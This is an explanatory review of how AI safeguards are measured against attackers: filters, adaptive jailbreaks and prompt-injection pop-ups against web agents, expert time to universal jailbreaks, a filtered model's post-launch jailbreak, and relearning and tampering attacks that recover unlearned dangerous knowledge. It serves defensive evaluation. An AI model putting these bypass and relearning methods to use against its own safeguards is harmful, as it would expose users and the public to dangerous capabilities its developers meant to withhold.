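A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. An input filter reads the request before the main model answers, and an output filter reads the answer before the user does. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the answer. An output filter can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request if it detects the harm. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but withholds more answers from innocent users.

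Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes filters that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and send them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to catch some harmless requests too, and at launch they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most biology questions went to the weaker model. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the biology filter's rules to let benign uses through.

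Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8. Only the extra filters keep Fable 5's users from reaching the same hacking skills.

Someone who attacks a filtered model has to get a harmful answer and also escape detection. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, combine the two into one rate:

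$$\text{eASR}=\text{ASR}\times(1-\text{TPR})$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that make the model comply, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share that the filter catches. If 80% of the prompts work on the model and the filter catches 85% of them, the attacker succeeds with 12% of all prompts (0.80 × 0.15). This calculation is exact only if the filter catches working and non-working prompts equally often. A prompt disguised well enough to fool the filter may also confuse the model, in which case the attacker succeeds less often than the calculation predicts.

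### Five tiers of attacker

For refusals and filters, a useful series of attackers runs from someone who copies old prompts to someone who has the model itself.

| Attacker | What they work with | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Published prompts that worked elsewhere | Possible | Possible |
| Generic automated attack | A search method built for other targets | Possible if it needs only replies, or if the attacker prepares the text on another model | Possible, including methods that need gradients |
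| Responsive | The defence's own refusals, blocks and replies, which guide changes of approach | Possible within limits on queries and accounts | Possible without limits |
| Score-reading | Token probabilities or a filter's confidence score | Only if the provider returns them | Possible |
| Weight-holding | The weights, and perhaps further training | Only after a theft or with inside help | Possible for anyone |

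The tiers describe access and effort. An attacker in any tier may or may not have read a description of the defence, so a tester has to state separately whether the attacker has read one.

Many products mix the two columns. A company may run an open-weight model behind its own private filter, so an attacker can practise on a copy of the model but not on the filter. The tester should give a separate tier for each part. People who download a model can leave out the filter, so only the safeguards in the weights remain, and further training may undo those. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for most of the leading developers.

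Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested attackers who had both the model's weights and the filter protecting it. HiddenDetect, a filter that looks for signs of refusal in the model's internal states, caught almost none of their prompts. The attackers got a harmful answer without detection 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% of the time on Vicuna, both small open-weight models. The researchers' own filter, which follows a prompt's path through all the model's layers, still caught 85% of prompts on Vicuna when the attacker knew how it worked. But they designed both the filter and the attack on it, and designers' own tests have often been weak, as Tramèr and colleagues found with image classifiers.

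### Twelve defences and a generous budget

Nasr and colleagues mostly tested intermediate levels of attacker knowledge. They evaluated twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, and considered three kinds of attacker access: full access to the weights, output scores, or text alone. For each defence, they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to succeed. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences.

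Most of the designers had reported success rates near zero. The table shows the share of attacked tasks on which the new attacks succeeded.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
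| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every trial |
| | MELON | 76% or 95%, depending on the attacker's knowledge |

The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Only Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had previously had attack success rates as low as 1% under fixed attacks.

Attacks on MELON give the best evidence of how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again, since those actions probably came from hidden instructions. The researchers' search program succeeded on 76% of tasks without knowledge of the defence and on 95% with full knowledge of it. Keeping MELON secret would therefore have protected about one task in five from this attacker.

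In the tests of separate filters, the search program received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which is more access than most outsiders have. The contestants had less information but still got 123 injections past the filters under the strictest setting. On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants had a combined success rate of 100%, compared with 69% for the search program. But the human figure counts a scenario as beaten if any of the several hundred contestants beat it, so one person working alone would presumably succeed less often.

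Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. This is a reasonable test of a claim that a defence is robust, but it does not measure the cost of the attack. A defence that costs $5 to break and one that costs $5,000 would both have an attack success rate close to 100%. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters have practical value against unskilled attackers, which the success rates were not meant to measure.

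### What ten tries can do

A much smaller budget is often enough. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for web agents, AI systems that click and type on websites for a user. The test pages had pop-ups that looked harmless but led the agent to download a file, enter login details or grant a permission. One kind of agent saw only screenshots of the page, while the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields.

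The researchers compared three attackers. The unaware attacker knew the website and the user's task but not the defence, and used a fixed pop-up. The adaptive attacker knew how the defence worked, including its instructions and decision rules, but didn't have its weights. It could test up to ten versions of each page. The third attacker took pages that had worked on one agent and reused them against a different agent with the same defence, without querying that agent first.

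Without any defence, the unaware attacker succeeded in 92.0% of runs against the screenshot agent and 89.3% against the agent with the list. These are the results for four of the defences:

| Defence | Screenshot agent: unaware | Screenshot agent: adaptive | Agent with list: unaware | Agent with list: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
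| In-Context Defense | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| WARD-2B | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |

SnapGuard looked strong against the unaware attacker, but nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity. On the agent with the list, plain borders in the screenshots happened to trigger that check, so some of the protection was accidental, and it mostly disappeared once an attacker could adjust the page.

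WARD-2B is more typical. In 16 of the 21 combinations of defence and agent, the unaware attacker already succeeded at least 87% of the time, so adapting the attack to the defence could add little. Adaptation raised the average success rate across all the defences only from about 80% to 92%. Several of the same defences had stopped almost every attack in an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly stated their malicious purpose. A better fixed attack defeated them, even though the attacker still knew nothing about the defence. Robustness to static attacks can therefore mean very little if those attacks were easy to spot.

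The reused pages succeeded against two other agents in about 84% to 95% of runs, averaged over the defences. The attacker made no queries to the protected agent, so a limit on queries would not have stopped the attack.

The researchers also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The retrained version stopped every attack, but it raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 77% for the agent with the list. The test apparently used the fixed pages, since the success rates given for comparison, 91.5% and 87.0%, are those of the unaware attacker. An attacker with ten tries against the retrained version might well have found a way through.

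### More knowledge or more attempts?

The adaptive attacker in the web-agent study knew the defence and had ten tries, and the results don't separate the effects of these two advantages. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) come closer to separating them in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. They tested two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 300 harmful requests, first with one fixed prompt per request, then with another language model that made up to ten attempts at each, reading the replies as it went. The attacking model could see only text and wasn't told which defence it faced.

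The researchers tested a self-reminder, which tells the model to decline harmful requests, and a version of Spotlighting that marks the user's whole message as data. Their own layered defence combines both and has the model check its answer for harm before releasing it. The table shows the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen, one fixed prompt | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, one fixed prompt | Llama, ten attempts |
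|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, tests with fixed prompts showed no clear difference between the self-reminder and Spotlighting. When the attacker had ten attempts, it beat Spotlighting about twice as often as it beat the self-reminder. A company that relied on the fixed prompts alone could easily have chosen the worse defence for that model.

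To find out what the attacker gained from reading replies, the researchers repeated the attack on Qwen with the replies hidden, telling the attacking model only that each attempt had failed. On a sample of 100 requests, the attack succeeded against the undefended model on 70, compared with 72 when the attacker could read the replies and 33 with fixed prompts. Against the layered defence, the figures were 41, 48 and 11. Most of the gain over fixed prompts came from being able to try again. Limiting the number of attempts might protect such a system more than making its refusals less informative.

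That conclusion may not extend to better attackers. The attacking model had only about seven billion parameters, and a skilled person or a stronger model might learn much more from a refusal.

The output check was the most useful part of the layered defence. On Qwen with fixed prompts, adding the self-reminder to Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate by only about two points, to 18.3%, and then adding the output check lowered it to 9.7%. The two input measures tended to fail on the same requests because both depend on the model following an added instruction while it processes the attacker's text, whereas the output check examines the answer on its own.

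The layered defence also refused more harmless requests. On questions written to sound dangerous, false refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Most of these false refusals came from the input measures.

An earlier version of the defence was designed to spare harmless users by applying its safeguards only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the attacker's successes. A filter that controls when the other safeguards switch on can therefore become the weakest part of the system.

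Bayoumi and colleagues ran all the attacks on one consumer graphics card, at about four minutes per request, so even a small company could afford such a test. They also took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and tried them on Llama with the same defence, and only 7% worked. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues' pages transferred far better, perhaps because most of the defences in that study hardly worked.

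### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

Government testers have measured how long their experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which roughly indicates the effort an attacker would need. Davies uses the term for a method that lets a user get consistent help with a harmful process over many exchanges, not just one offensive reply.

By this measure, some safeguards became much harder to beat in 2025. Davies reports that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* limits the finding to two models and certain categories of harmful request, and adds that AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

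Davies gives about 5 hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer can protect one topic well and leave another almost unprotected, so a single figure for a whole model would mislead. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies credits improved resistance to engineering work on safeguards.

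Counting expert hours distinguishes a model that is broken in 10 minutes from one that is broken in 7 hours, which Nasr and colleagues' method would not. But 7 hours is still less than a working day, and the figure depends on who the experts are and what tools they have. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, the hours an expert needed without it are a much weaker guide to the effort an attack takes.

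### How Anthropic reported the strength of Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it published results for several tiers of attacker. An outside partner sent the model single harmful requests about hacking, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. This test covers attackers who use fixed prompts.

Anthropic's own automated attack was more demanding. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the attack could take up to 400 turns and backtrack whenever a filter blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

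In a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. How reassuring is that? Suppose that jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is then

$$P(\text{none})=e^{-\lambda T}$$

For T = 1,000, this chance falls below 5% only if λ is above about 0.003. The result is therefore compatible with a universal jailbreak turning up about once every 330 hours, which a small team could work in a few weeks. It also matters how the hours are divided, because a thousand hours from 200 people who each gave up after five would be weak evidence about what one expert could do in a hundred. Anthropic itself reports that AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

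The bounty was part of a testing effort that Anthropic says totalled thousands of hours and involved the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff, none of whom had found a universal jailbreak. The June system card concludes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

### What counts as a successful jailbreak

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

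Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor jailbreak, which unlocks only requests that the filters block as a precaution, rather than a narrow one, which unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, or a universal one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. This jailbreak would not count as a failure in a test that counts only universal ones, yet it was enough to take the product off the market. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company also rejected a hacker's separate jailbreak claim, made soon after the launch.

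Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during routine coding. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how often someone who has studied the new filter would get past it.

Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The draft separates skill in hacking from skill in manipulating language models. An attacker with only one of these skills may be poor at jailbreaks or unable to use the resulting code.

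A jailbreak can lose its importance as other tools improve. One that revealed the Log4Shell vulnerability before its discovery in 2021 would have scored highly under the draft, but today it would score zero for capability gain because every scanner can find the flaw.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, the top level of the new scale. This doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak, because a method that unlocks many hacking tasks might be rated below critical if it takes months of specialist work to discover. The rules about what to block have also changed. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, so some of what the Amazon researchers needed a jailbreak to get in June may no longer require one.

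## Unlearning of dangerous knowledge

Unlearning, unlike refusal training and filters, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model's weights. It has often appeared to succeed in tests where attackers can only ask the model questions, but tests where they can also train the model mostly show that the knowledge is still there.

### Removal and suppression

Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset D and then wants it to forget a part of that data, D_f. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, call unlearning exact if the result has the same distribution as a model trained only on the rest:

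$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),D_f)\overset{d}{=}\mathcal{A}(D\setminus D_f)$$

Here 𝒜 is the training procedure and 𝒰 the unlearning procedure. The definition compares distributions because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. SISA achieves exact unlearning by splitting the training data into parts and, when items are deleted, retraining only on what remains of the part that contained them, but even this takes too much computation for large language models. Most methods are therefore approximate and only try to make the two models behave alike.

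A model can behave as if it had forgotten a fact that its weights still contain. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in a way that rules this out. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the correct answer and θ the weights before unlearning, the method has removed the fact only if

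$$I(\mathcal{U}(\theta);Y)=0$$

Mutual information, I, measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. Here it is zero if a correct answer of 1949 would have led to the same weights after unlearning, apart from random variation. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. If the weights still depend on the answer, the method has only suppressed the fact, and someone may find a way to recover it.

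Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, add an intermediate level, at which the model's internal representation of the knowledge is weaker but still present. They survey the main families of unlearning methods and find none that achieves true forgetting.

### What unlearning trains a model to do

Most methods start from the finished model and adjust its weights to balance two aims. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, write the general objective as

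$$\theta_u=\arg\min_{\theta}\left[L_f(\theta;D_f)+\gamma L_r(\theta;D_r)\right]$$

D_r is the retain set, which represents the knowledge the model should keep, and γ sets the weight of the retain loss L_r. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, L_f is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so minimising it makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. L_r is typically the ordinary loss on the retain set, which keeps the model's other abilities intact. The model may lose the ability to write coherent text if γ is too small, and may still answer the forbidden questions if γ is too large.

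This objective rewards a model for no longer producing the forgotten text, whether or not the information is still in its weights.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which the creators of the WMDP benchmark introduced alongside it, works on the model's internal states instead of its output. Let h_θ(x) be the activations at a chosen layer when the model reads text x. The two losses are then

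$$L_f=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2,\qquad L_r=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

where u is a fixed random direction, c a scaling factor and θ₀ the original weights. On a forbidden topic, the activations move towards meaningless noise, and the model tends to write gibberish. On other topics they stay close to what they were. To do this, the model still has to recognise the forbidden topic. RMU also changes only a small part of the network, so much of what the other layers stored may survive.

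### Attackers who can ask, train or compare

For unlearning, an attacker's access matters at least as much as their knowledge of the method.

| Attacker | What they can do | Who this might be |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the test questions | Send the benchmark's questions as written | A developer making a first check |
| Rephrases them | Change the wording or format, combine topics, try jailbreaks | Any user of a chatbot |
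| Fine-tunes through an interface | Upload training examples without seeing the weights | A customer of a company that sells fine-tuning |
| Has the weights | Train the model freely and alter its internal states | Anyone, if the weights are public |
| Also has an earlier version | Compare the model before and after unlearning | An insider, or anyone if the earlier version is public |

Attackers who train the model also differ in the data they have, which may be unrelated text, public text on a related subject, or part of the forget set itself. Any model will learn dangerous material with enough training on it, so a result means little unless the tester also states how much data the attacker had and how long they trained the model.

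Papers don't always use the standard labels for attacker knowledge in the same way. Shankar and colleagues classify relearning from a small dataset as a grey-box attack, while Yan and colleagues call it white-box.

Rephrasing a question can be enough to recover unlearned information. Thaker and colleagues used only ordinary English questions on the benchmark's subject, with no automated search. Questions that touched on both forgotten and retained topics exposed supposedly unlearned information, or showed that the model had lost knowledge it should have kept. Deeb and Roger mention an earlier attempt to unlearn the Harry Potter books, in which changing the question format recovered some of the information.

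### Relearning from harmless text

Three studies from 2024 did the most to change how researchers test unlearning. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined relearning, in which further training recovers unlearned knowledge. The attacker could fine-tune the unlearned model, directly or through a company's interface, but did not have the original model or the full forget set.

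In one experiment, the researchers chose 15 WMDP questions whose answers the model had unlearned. They found public articles on related subjects and had a language model write paragraphs of general background from them, making sure that no paragraph answered a test question directly. After fine-tuning on this text, the unlearned model answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for relevance and helpfulness. The average score rose from 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent to 6.2 after relearning, close to the original model's score. These scores are weaker evidence than an expert's judgement that the answers would work.

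A simpler experiment suggests why harmless text has this effect. Hu and colleagues had a model memorise lists of common names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn them. They retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". The model produced "Anthony Mark" again in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once. Restoring one piece of knowledge apparently restores others strongly associated with it.

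The content of the training text matters too. Text that ended in "Anthony" brought the pair back in 100% of tests, lists of women's names in 20%, and gibberish in 9%. A company that screens fine-tuning data for dangerous material might therefore miss the text most useful to an attacker, because it can be harmless in itself and about a related subject. Hu and colleagues did not test their attack against such screening.

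### Is unlearning stronger than refusal training?

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared two unlearning methods, RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO), with refusal training on the same topics. NPO is a more restrained variant of gradient ascent. Their attacker had the modified model's weights and, for some attacks, the original model. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4% and guessing would give 25%.

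| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Altering internal states, using the original model | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

RMU did worse than refusal training against every attack in the table, although it was meant to be stronger. It did better than refusal training at hiding answers from a tool that reads them from the model's intermediate layers. NPO was the most robust overall, but it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.1% to 52.1%.

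Researchers had previously reported that GCG, the automated attack that tunes a string of text, did not work on RMU. Łucki and colleagues modified GCG to suit the defence, which produced the results in the table's second row. The noise that RMU adds can disrupt an unmodified GCG attack, so the earlier failures were partly due to using an attack poorly suited to the defence.

Łucki and colleagues describe the ten retain-set examples as unrelated to the dangerous knowledge. The examples contained none of that knowledge, but the retain set includes subjects such as general biology, which Hu and colleagues might have counted as loosely related. "Unrelated data" is therefore too vague to describe what an attacker has. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the lost accuracy under all three protections.

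Access to both the original model and the unlearned copy helps a researcher find out what the unlearned weights still contain, much as an informed attacker helps a designer of voice anonymisers. A real attacker who had the original would already have the dangerous knowledge and wouldn't need to attack the unlearned copy. Access to both models did not always produce the strongest attack, however. Against NPO, altering internal states with the original model's help recovered less knowledge than fine-tuning on ten harmless examples.

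These multiple-choice accuracies may overstate how much a real attacker would gain, since someone who wants working instructions needs correct written answers. The tuned text helped RMU models pick the right option, but their written answers were often wrong and overconfident. Hu and colleagues also found that RMU models easily relearned multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

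When fine-tuning restores a model's ability to answer a question after unlearning, it may have uncovered knowledge the model still had or taught it something new. The number of training steps doesn't show which happened, because nobody knows how many steps a model that really lacked the knowledge would have needed.

Deeb and Roger avoided the problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another. One of their datasets consists of questions about the years in which various twentieth-century events took place. They made a model unlearn all the events, retrained it on the correct years for four-fifths of them, called T, and tested it on the remaining fifth, V. Learning the dates in T doesn't help the model guess those in V, so if it answers correctly on V after retraining, it must have kept those dates in its weights.

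Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The researchers measured success by

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

The three unlearning methods tested were RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

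This measure slightly overstates the attacker's success, because a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. The attacked model's margin over guessing would then be about 79% of the original's.

The results were different when the researchers fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. By comparison, a model that had never seen the birth years got at most 31.2% of the questions right after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to undo. Benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then test whether it forgets them may therefore make unlearning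 look more effective than it is.

A high recovery rate proves that a method left the information in the weights, but a low one does not prove removal, because the method might hide each fact in a different way, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to imitate this by training a model to conceal certain people's birth years while giving other people's. Its accuracy on the concealed years fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. They caution that hidden knowledge in ordinary models may behave differently. Their method also cannot test whether a model has unlearned a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into independent facts.

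### Tampering as a test of models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, included attacks on weights and internal states in a general test. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked 65 versions of the resulting models with 11 attacks, five that changed only the input and six that tampered with the model. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and a score for the quality of ordinary conversation for four of the unlearning methods.

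| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting looks almost perfect, and better than RMU, against attackers who can only write prompts. RMU protects better once the attacker can tamper with the model, though neither method does well. TAR, which was built to resist tampering, kept accuracy down to 36%, but the model trained with it could barely hold a conversation. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning undid the best unlearning methods.

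They recommend tampering tests even for models whose weights will stay private, because a model that survives fine-tuning should also survive prompts nobody has thought of yet. This provides a safety margin, as when engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load. In their experiments, the best fine-tuning attack usually recovered more than the best input attack, so it could give a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might do. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in attack success, which suggests that results from a few attacks can help predict the others.

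The estimate may be far too cautious for a company that hosts the rerouted model and allows no fine-tuning, because the best known attack available against it reaches 28%, not 66%. The 28% figure comes from tests of five input attacks, and a better one could exceed it.

An attacker would tamper with a model whose weights are public, but Che and colleagues note that Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3 without including tampering in its reported safety testing.

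### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Developers can avoid having to remove dangerous knowledge by keeping it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about dangerous biology. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

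Filtering of this kind produces something close to the model that unlearning tries to imitate, though it is not itself unlearning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as protections added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting). The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

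The experiment also provides part of the comparison that earlier relearning studies lacked. A model that never learned the material needs a lot of training to acquire it. When an unlearned model recovers within a few dozen steps, the most likely explanation is that it still had the knowledge.

Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, says in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. This claim goes further than the results, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against that, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information.

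The models were also fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered version answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. And a developer who discovers after training that some topic is dangerous can't filter it out without retraining the model from scratch.

### An attacker with 400 samples and 150 steps

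Other researchers have tried to make unlearning harder to reverse. PRISM, a method by Yan and colleagues, looks for weights at which small changes have little effect on what the model has forgotten, so that an attacker has to train for longer to undo the unlearning. Yan and colleagues state their threat model in unusual detail. The attacker has the unlearned weights and part of the forget set, but no earlier version of the model, and can use at most 400 samples, 150 training steps and one graphics card.

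The relearning tests used the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles, not dangerous knowledge. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the model's output matches the original text or the correct answers. The last column gives the score after the longest attack on each dataset (100 steps for the books and 150 for the news).

| Material and task | Original model | After unlearning | After relearning |
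|---|---|---|---|
| Books: continue a passage | 99.7 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| Books: answer questions | 45.9 | 0.0 | 33.0 |
| News: continue a passage | 58.3 | 0.0 | 57.3 |
| News: answer questions | 63.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 |

PRISM did better than most other methods on the books, where the model still could not recite the text after relearning. But the model recovered about 70% of its original score on questions, and it could recite the news articles almost as well as before unlearning. The models had also learned both sets of texts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found knowledge learned that way easier to unlearn than knowledge from pretraining.

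Yan and colleagues justify the cap by arguing that a method which fails against such a limited attacker is unlikely to withstand a stronger one. That is right, and it allows a firm conclusion about the news articles. But a method that withstands the limited attacker may still fail against a stronger one. The low recitation score for the books shows only that this attack did not recover the text within 100 steps, and the score was still rising when the attack ended. Yan and colleagues call their limits "conservative but realistic". These limits favour the defence, whereas a conservative assumption in a safety test would normally favour the attacker.

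Even within the cap, an attacker might do better than the results in the table. Training for 100 steps on only 100 samples from the books raised the recitation score to 13.3 and the question score to 37.5. Both are higher than in the table, which apparently reports the attack with 400 samples. The difference may be chance, but an attacker with 400 samples could choose to use only 100 of them.

Someone who has downloaded a model can train it for more than 150 steps. Judging by the training speeds in the paper, an attack of that length would probably take less than an hour on one card, so ten times as many steps would still cost very little. The limits of 400 examples and 150 steps would make more sense for a company that keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning, since it could enforce them. It would then have to stop customers from using several accounts or fine-tuning the same model repeatedly.

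Xu and colleagues consider how unlearned knowledge can also return through quantisation, even if nobody intends an attack. People often quantise a model, storing its weights less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Their method, FIT, handles up to 300 deletion requests in a row, and they report that it resists both relearning and quantisation better than the methods they compared it with. They too fine-tuned their models on synthetic text before unlearning it, so the results may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

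### When a narrow threat model is enough

Few unlearning papers describe the attacker as explicitly as Yan and colleagues do. Thaker and colleagues complain that most state no threat model. They surveyed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82% judged success by questions on a forget set and a retain set. Without a threat model, readers can't tell whether a method should withstand a curious user, a customer with a fine-tuning account or someone with the weights. When an attack succeeds, the method's designers can reply that they never meant to stop that attacker.

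This reply can be reasonable. RMU's designers assumed that attackers would only be able to query the model, so Łucki and colleagues' fine-tuning results don't show that RMU fails at its intended purpose. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. EleutherAI, one of the organisations that ran the filtering study, says in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that suppression after training is plausible only where people use a model through interfaces that its developer monitors. Such a developer can also filter prompts, and Hu and colleagues expect that their relearning attack might then not work on its own.

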